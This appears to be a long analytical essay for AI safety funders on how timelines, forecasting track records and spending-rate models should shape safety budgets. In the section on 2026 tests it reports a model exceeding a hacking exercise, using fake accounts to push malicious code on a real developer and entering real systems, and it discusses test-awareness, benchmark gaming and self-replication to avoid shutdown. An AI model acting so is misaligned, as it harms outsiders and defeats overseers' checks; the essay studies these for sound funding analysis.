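The third link runs in the opposite direction, since the arrival date can also affect the danger. If preparation takes years, an earlier arrival raises r because less of the preparation will be finished. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks AI smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years, and argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety.

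How much r rises also depends on what happens after AGI. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but worry little about it think AI will then take a long time to transform the physical world. Someone who expects a decade between AGI in 2028 and AI able to overpower governments expects more time to notice and fix problems than someone who expects a year, so the two can agree on the date of AGI and still have good reasons to disagree about r.

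### Moving a budget

For a funder, doubling r will often matter more than a large change in dates. Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between AI safety and other causes, and returns diminish at a rate that makes it best to fund each in proportion to its expected value. The funder gives AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, 40% in 2031–2040 and 40% later, with a median in 2038. The risk given AI is 10% in every window, but a safety grant removes half as much of that risk if AI arrives by 2030 as it would if AI arrived later, because it has less time to work.

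If a grant's effect is 1 in the early window and 2 in each of the others, the value of safety work is 0.2 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 × 2, or 18. Suppose the other causes are also worth 18. Now suppose one argument changes the three arrival probabilities to 40%, 40% and 20%, which brings the median forward to 2033, and another doubles the risk without changing the dates.

| View | Value of safety work | Safety's share of $100 million |
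|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | $50 million |
| Median five years earlier | 16 | $47 million |
| Risk given AI doubled | 36 | $67 million |

Moving the median earlier cuts safety funding by $3 million because it puts more probability on early dates, when grants have little time to work. If the risk were 20% in the early window, 10% in the middle and 5% later, and other causes were still worth as much as safety at the start, the same change in dates would add $3 million. Doubling the risk would add $17 million in either case. With these probabilities, the change in dates doubles the chance of the early window, so it could add $17 million only if grants did all their good in that window.

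The example assumes that the doubled risk is as easy to reduce as the original one. An argument that raises r by showing that alignment is harder may also mean that research removes a smaller share of the risk. If that share halves, the effects cancel and the budget should stay the same. A funder persuaded by Bensinger and colleagues would therefore want to know whether money can still help, and might prefer policy work to technical research.

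### Alarm that people can see coming

People can also use theory to account for evidence they have not yet seen. Under Carlsmith's account of "predictable updating", which includes the GPT-6 example, if people expect to become more alarmed later, and with good reason, they should include that in today's estimate. Suppose a funder puts r at 5%, but thinks there is a 40% chance that within a year an AI will deceive people in a way alarming enough to raise r to 15%. Even if a year without such an event would lower r to zero, the expected value of r after a year is 6%, so 5% is too low. If such a year would lower r only to 4%, r should be 8.4% today.

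Carlsmith concludes from this that nobody should think there is more than a one in x chance that their probability will later grow x-fold. His example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk of AI catastrophe at one in five million. Someone with that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise it above 0.2%. The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who is waiting for a paper in *Nature*. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise the sceptic's estimate to more than 1%, the estimate should already be above 0.1%.

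Some increases in worry are predictable and still reasonable. Katja Grace suggested the example of a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so they start with an 8% risk of death. There is an 80% chance that they will find no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. News that AGI is close has the same effect as the missing sign: it raises the overall risk by raising p, while r stays the same. But a passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% on seeing no sign has either learned something about the waterfall's size or was wrong before.

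People who expect to become more alarmed about AI should raise their estimate of the risk now only if that later alarm would be justified. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will feel more likely once they are on the plane and should ignore that feeling. On AI, he tends to trust his later self, who will have seen more.

Public institutions usually move later than an individual following this rule would. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares scientific norms to those of a court, which excludes some useful evidence so that people with different starting views can agree on a verdict. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide, probably about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. A funder can act on a good theoretical argument before a government reasonably would, but then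 gives up some of the protection against bias that scientific norms provide.

### Tests of the theory in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. It argued that the models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from the remaining misalignment. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grew.

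Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

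The reason for the low rating matters more to a funder than the rating itself. In Carlsmith's terms, METR doubted that the July models could cause humanity to lose power, the fifth premise, but it did not find the third premise, that alignment is hard, to be false. Safety that depends on limited ability ends when more capable models arrive, which may be soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review is good evidence that those models won't cause a catastrophe, but weak evidence about r for transformative AI.

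The year's incidents provide more direct evidence about how models pursue goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

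Anthropic also found four cases in which its models entered real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. Such behaviour was therefore rare overall, but most of those transcripts probably gave a model little opportunity for it. The rate of 9 in 43 comes from a single hacking exercise and is no better as a general estimate.

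Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These faults fit the prediction that a capable system will deceive people and seek access when that helps it reach a goal. But the testers had set that goal, and these accounts give no evidence that the models had a lasting aim of gaining power. Suppose such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if the theory is broadly right and a 50% chance if models are merely reckless. Someone who gave the theory a 10% chance should then raise it to about 17%. Anyone who already expected such incidents from reckless models should raise their estimate by less.

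Newer models behaved better when the institute tested them, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Cotra raises a similar doubt about alignment benchmarks, since training may teach models to game them. If a model can recognise a test, it will probably pass whether or not it is aligned. A good result then has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change r.

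## Which kinds of evidence have predicted AI progress best

Extending measured trends has probably been the best way to predict AI progress one to three years ahead. Most experts expected less progress than occurred, and superforecasters, who usually start from base rates, expected even less. Theoretical arguments about alignment have barely been tested, because they mainly concern AI that nobody has built yet. All these track records are short and cover benchmark scores much better than AI's effects on the world.

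### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and answered many shorter-term questions. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

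| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts came closer every time. Each result favours the experts' view of AI by a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this is valid only if the results are independent. They largely reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the combined ratio should be much closer to 3.

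The experts' lead disappears when all 38 questions are counted. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant differences between groups. Climate experts were too optimistic. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected more progress in their own technology than superforecasters did, and only the AI experts were right to. In 2022 it would have been hard to tell which group of experts to trust.

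Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have been a bad way to forecast AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Someone consulting a panel should therefore use its median, and look for a good reason wherever that median departs from the trend.

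Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' misses are a reason to doubt their later dates for AI, but they don't help a funder choose between high and low estimates of r, the risk given arrival. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

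### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better at predicting benchmark results over a single year. Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who had answered a survey about 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value before 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
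| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

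Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Some had not extended the trend and had reasoned loosely that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw attention to their models' hacking ability.

Trend extrapolation underestimated AI revenue. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, and they started from an outdated figure. Even tripling the correct starting figure, which Epoch AI puts at about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They had doubted that AI could give much help to people without expert training.

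Since people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late did about equally well, their disagreement must come partly from what they think benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagree about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AI that can do every job. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle it.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was a riskier forecast because it described a whole sequence of events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with actual events and found that they had moved at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes 13 to 17 months.

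The scenario correctly predicted that coding automation would be the main development of early 2026. It also put Chinese AI about six months behind the leading American models. The gap on Epoch's index was about four months, though the project thinks the index may understate it. The scenario also predicted that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there is no sign that it has. The project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the scenario's leading company. The scenario's biggest error was to predict much more public concern about AI than there has been, a mistake the 421 forecasters also made.

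The scenario's writers graded it themselves and left out some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. Still, their median dates were later than the scenario's, so a somewhat slower pace roughly fits those medians. Few other forecasts published in early 2025 were as specific and as accurate.

The grade for one important measure, AI's effect on the speed of AI research, changed quickly. In August it was well behind the scenario, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of that effect at the scenario's start. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the forecasters placed it five months ahead. Research probably didn't speed up that much in three months, so the change mostly reflects uncertainty in the measurement, and a funder should be careful about treating either grade as precise.

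### The Riemann hypothesis and the panel's forecast

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

It happened the next year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified the proof with several proof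 checkers the day after the announcement.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer points out that only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems had ever been solved. One solution in the 25 years since the prizes began suggests that the chance of anyone solving another is about 4% a year, or 18% over five years. The panel's median forecast of 20% by 2030 was little higher, so a forecaster could have come close to it without knowing anything about AI. The trend in AI's mathematical ability would have been a better guide.

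One surprise would be weak evidence against a panel that forecast 10%, but forecasters in 2022 had also underestimated AI's progress on MATH and at the olympiad. The result should also change how much weight each panellist gets. A quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. On this question alone, the evidence favours someone who said 50% over someone who said 10% by five to one.

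A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), remains open. It asks when an AI working independently will solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. The Riemann proof does not meet the requirement that the AI work independently. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

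### What a proof shows about other work

The proof shows that AI can help find an extremely long argument when a computer can check each step, but it is much weaker evidence about work that people have to judge by reading. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical prose passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can rely on the result without understanding why it is true, because a computer has checked it, but a company would have little use for a business plan that nobody could read.

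Ord argues that in mathematics, AI is starting to automate proof but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, which takes more than settling conjectures, whereas AI companies mainly want a method that trains a better model, and they can measure whether it does. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, which helped AI in mathematics, may therefore be even more useful in AI research.

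One critic objected that someone must first choose a measurement that AI cannot game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies that good measurements already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. These are reasonable measures of general ability, but developers would still have to stop models from exploiting flaws in them.

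Patel also says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and gives the example of a model that can solve a Millennium Prize Problem but can't replace a video editor. The mathematics results, like METR's assessment of Anthropic, should therefore change forecasts for automated AI research more than forecasts for AI that can do every job.

### Why arguments moved few people

Participants in the 2022 tournament could earn money by persuading others. Even so, Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few of them changed their minds, even among the most active. By the end, the median expert estimated a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster estimated 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

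In the discussion of those results, several participants blamed the format. They argued through written comments, often with strangers, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the original reasoning by then. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The groups also differed from the start. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about AI.

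A smaller project in April and May 2023 removed some of these obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, wrote and talked on video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of what followed.

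| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

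The two sides almost agreed about when powerful AI would exist. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. They disagreed far more about what would follow. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by those probabilities gives a rough r of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

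Much of the disagreement came from the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. An argument that depends on one of these assumptions will seem weak to someone who holds the other, even if that person follows every step. But the groups gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

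### Questions that might change minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if it could, and the concerned group would worry less if it couldn't, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

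The answer to a question can change one person's risk estimate a lot without doing much to reduce their disagreement with someone else. The institute gives an example of a useful crux for someone who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by probability, the two estimates still average 25%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. But the questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability get much of the attention in public debate, but they were weak cruxes for both groups.

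The 2026 incidents with Anthropic's models are closer than anything available in 2023 to the evidence the sceptics wanted, but they fall short because testers had set the models' goals.

A later pilot found a question that brought people much closer together, although it concerned the pace of AI research, not extinction. In 2025 METR and the institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

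| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition closed most of the gap, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their odds from about 1:11 to about 1:4.6, which implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.5. Both groups said that AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would tell them little because many already expected it by 2027. The longer projects were informative partly because people were less sure that AI would master them.

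The experts and superforecasters agreed about the speed of research but not about its effects. Participants estimated the probability of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each at least 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that, and many expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such sudden changes. The survey had only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so these medians could easily change in a larger survey.

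METR's November assessment gives an early indication of how the acceleration question may turn out. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was roughly double its earlier pace, or 1.4 times the earlier pace when models from other companies were included. Both figures are below three, and METR used a different baseline period from the survey's. But more than two years remain before 2029, and a superforecaster who began at 8% has some reason to go higher.

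### Where Patel and Erdil part

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, changed his mind about AI timelines in 2026 because of results, after long debates. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he had given AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

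AI's progress in mathematics and METR's assessment were both major reasons. Patel also cites figures from the companies. The heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers are handing over much more work, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes as a result. They also overlap with METR's findings, so they should add only a little to an estimate that already includes the assessment.

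Two weeks later, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. A 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu had been titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. He and the previous forecaster now both expect AI much sooner than they did, but their dates are still about a decade apart.

Erdil and Patel disagree about whether AI can greatly speed up its own improvement without more hardware. In the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which developers have a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Better AI uses that pool more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this within three years. Patel expects automated research to produce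 as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

A simple model shows why this one disagreement matters so much. Suppose the first round of automated research makes AI development ten times as efficient, a gain of one order of magnitude, and each later round gains k times as much as the one before. If k is less than 1, the total gain in orders of magnitude is

1 / (1 − k)

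The loop produces gains of two orders of magnitude before fading if k is 0.5, and ten orders of magnitude if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the gains continue until something outside the model stops them, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. The first round is the same whether k is 0.5 or 0.9, so it can't be used to tell which value is right.

We can't estimate k confidently from current evidence. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which favours Patel's view, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind its conclusions. Patel also cites a study he commissioned of models' initial training on large amounts of text. It found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better model designs did, and that the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more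 of it artificially. If AI can do this filtering and generation, a fixed supply of real-world data limits progress less. But the study covers only one stage of training, and performance on tasks that depend on physical experience may be harder to improve this way.

The next year will test Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts better than further argument will. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam (a large online video game store) and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

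## The case for spending faster on AI safety when timelines shorten

A funder who shares Kokotajlo's view has about a year to spend money before superintelligence arrives, while one who shares Erdil's probably has more than a decade. Both must choose how fast to spend before finding out who is right. Money still invested when transformative AI arrives will not have funded any research or efforts to persuade governments, and there may be little time left to use it for either. So the sooner a funder expects transformative AI, the faster it makes sense to spend.

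How fast to spend on safety is a separate question from how much of a budget should go to it. Shorter timelines can slightly reduce safety's share, as in the $100 million example, but funders should still spend that share faster.

### The cost of waiting

Invested money grows, but AI may arrive before anyone spends it. With a 5% return and a 3% chance that AI arrives within the year, a dollar invested for a year provides an expected $1.02 of safety spending (1.05 × 0.97). With a 13% chance, it provides only $0.91.

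If every dollar did equal good, a funder should spend either everything now or nothing. But good projects are scarce, so doubling a year's spending usually produces less than twice as much useful work. Suppose that spending x in a year produces x^η units of work, where η is less than 1, and that work helps only if it comes before AI does. Money grows at a rate r, and AI arrives at a constant rate h. The best plan is then to spend a fixed share of the remaining money each year:

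(h − ηr) / (1 − η)

The median wait for AI is 0.69 / h. The table uses an η of 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces 23% more work.

| Median wait for AI | Best rate with 5% returns | Best rate with 10% returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18% a year | 16% a year |
| 10 years | 8% | 6% |
| 20 years | 3% | 1% |
| 40 years | 0.3% | keep saving |

If AI is expected in five years rather than ten, the best rate of spending more than doubles. Higher investment returns are a reason to save, but they make little difference when AI is close.

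### How Cook and Corlouer's model works

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much more detailed model. In it, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, for example by not causing an existential catastrophe. Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence and investment. Research covers technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is control over how others develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or legislation.

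Let M be the remaining money, r its rate of growth, and x and y the yearly spending on research and influence. Money then changes at the rate

rM − x − y

With Cook's preferred values, the stocks of research (R) and influence (I) change at these rates:

research: x^0.3 − 0.03R

influence: c × I^0.3 × y^0.2 − 0.25I

The small exponents on x and y represent diminishing returns, so doubling spending produces new research only 23% faster and new influence only 15% faster. The subtracted terms represent decay. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence halves in under three years because, for example, a developer the funder knows well may fall behind its rivals.

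The I^0.3 term means existing influence makes further influence cheaper. But c falls over time as other groups compete for developers' attention. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

Research and influence combine into one measure of preparedness, S, in which each can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If AGI arrives at time t, the probability that it goes well is

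Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where l and S₀ depend on how hard the problem is. The curve is S-shaped. The first preparations hardly raise the chance of success, later ones raise it quickly, and the last ones add little because success is already likely. Since the funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, the quantity to maximise is Q averaged over all arrival dates, weighted by their probability p(t):

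∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

The last factor, with d at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. A computer then searches for the spending path that maximizes this total.

Cook assumed $4 billion of starting money, growing by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. These inputs are rough guesses. Cook wrote, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more."

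### From 5% to 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% on some views. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030 and, in brackets, the relative gain in the model's measure of success over spending a constant 4% a year.

| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
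|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% a year (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

Earlier AGI raises the best spending rate in every row. A harder problem also raises it if AGI is near, but lowers it if AGI is decades away. This is probably because small efforts achieve little at the flat bottom of the S-curve, and a funder with enough time can save for a larger one.

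The S-curve also makes the best spending rate depend on the funder's wealth. A funder with ten times as much money should spend a much larger share of it each year, because it can reach the steep part of the curve.

A median of 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. Ord's median of 2038 is now twelve years away, so it falls between the first two columns. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than any in the table.

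Cook later ran the model with random values for nearly all the inputs, to find a spending rate that works reasonably well across many possible worlds. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The 35% figure therefore applies to a funder who is confident that AGI is near and safety is hard. Someone unsure about both should spend much more slowly, though perhaps faster than 6% now that many forecasts are earlier.

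The model can also include a late warning, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. The funder learns exactly how long remains before AGI and can spend a set fraction of the remaining money in that time. Cook expected last-minute research money to achieve little, and with an exponent of 0.05, doubling it increases what it achieves by less than 4%. Even so, being able to spend 10% of the money over six months raised the measure of success by 36%, and 20% over a year raised it by 56%. The warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, although one might expect a warning to make saving safer.

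### Doubts about the numbers

One critic of the model liked its general approach but thought it contained mistakes serious enough to make the exact rates unreliable. For example, the value of spending before the fire alarm, compared with spending after it, depended on whether the user entered money in millions or billions.

Suppose research spending is $100 million, with an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. In millions, 100^0.3 is about three times 100^0.05, so the earlier spending looks more productive, but in billions, 0.1^0.3 is about half of 0.1^0.05, so the later spending does. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so the mistake does not affect them. It does not affect the random runs either, because they use the same exponent before and after the alarm. But the gains of 36% and 56% from a fire alarm deserve little weight.

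The critic also questioned the assumption of a single funder. When several funders act separately, each has to guess how the others will respond, and a patient one might do better to save while the rest spend. Cook thought AI safety funders' goals were similar enough for the simplification to work. That argument is less convincing now that more large funders have entered the field.

Another reader suspected that spending much faster would do harm, perhaps by giving the field a reputation for waste, or that no worthwhile projects were left to fund. In the model, returns shrink smoothly and an extra dollar always does some good, so neither problem can arise.

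The estimate of starting money also soon became outdated. Cook used an estimate of $32.3 billion for the effective altruism movement's money, including the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed weeks later. Without that fortune, the movement's money had grown by 6–7% a year since 2015, not the 21% Cook calculated. Cook and Corlouer had tested growth of 5%, which lowered the best spending rate but still left it above the rate at which funders were spending.

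They think the model's biggest weakness is its assumption that only the funder's money produces research. If universities and AI companies do most of the research anyway, when the funder spends matters much less.

### Dickens's slower schedule

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) also found that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but at much lower rates. In this model, a single donor decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. Everyone dies unless total research passes some unknown threshold before AGI arrives. If it does, AGI goes well and the donor gains welfare equal to the logarithm of the money left over.

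| Median wait for AGI | Best schedule |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | a peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The best spending rates in Cook and Corlouer's model are 25–35% if AI is eight years away, while the best rate in Dickens's is 5% if AI is ten years away. The two models therefore differ most on short timelines, which now matter most to funders who expect AI soon.

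The models recommend different spending rates mainly because they value leftover money differently. Cook and Corlouer give it no value, while Dickens's donor is always reluctant to spend the last of it. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, which only minimised the chance of extinction, the donor spent a much larger share each decade and, under some conditions, spent everything at once.

How much the leftover money matters also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, because Dickens sets the value of extinction at zero. For a donor with $4 billion, losing half the money reduces the value of survival by 3% if the logarithm is applied to wealth in dollars, and by 8% if it is applied to wealth in millions of dollars. A donor who measures wealth in millions would therefore be less willing to spend.

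Dickens's model also leaves out two of Cook and Corlouer's reasons to spend early. Its donor buys only research, so the model doesn't include influence becoming more expensive. The donor can also turn any sum into research instantly, so one who saves too long can catch up in a single decade. In Cook and Corlouer's model, diminishing returns make such rapid spending less effective. Dickens's donor decides only once a decade, so the model can't show whether to spend faster within the next few years.

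William Kiely objected in the discussion that if friendly AGI secures an enormously valuable future, the donor's remaining savings hardly matter. Dickens meant the new version as a harder test, since a donor with nothing else to buy will obviously spend a lot on safety, and didn't claim it was more accurate. For money already set aside for safety, Kiely's objection seems right, and 5% is probably too low for someone who expects AGI within ten years. But the exact rates in Cook and Corlouer's table are too uncertain for such a funder to use them to choose between spending 15% and 30%.

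### Coefficient Giving's larger budget

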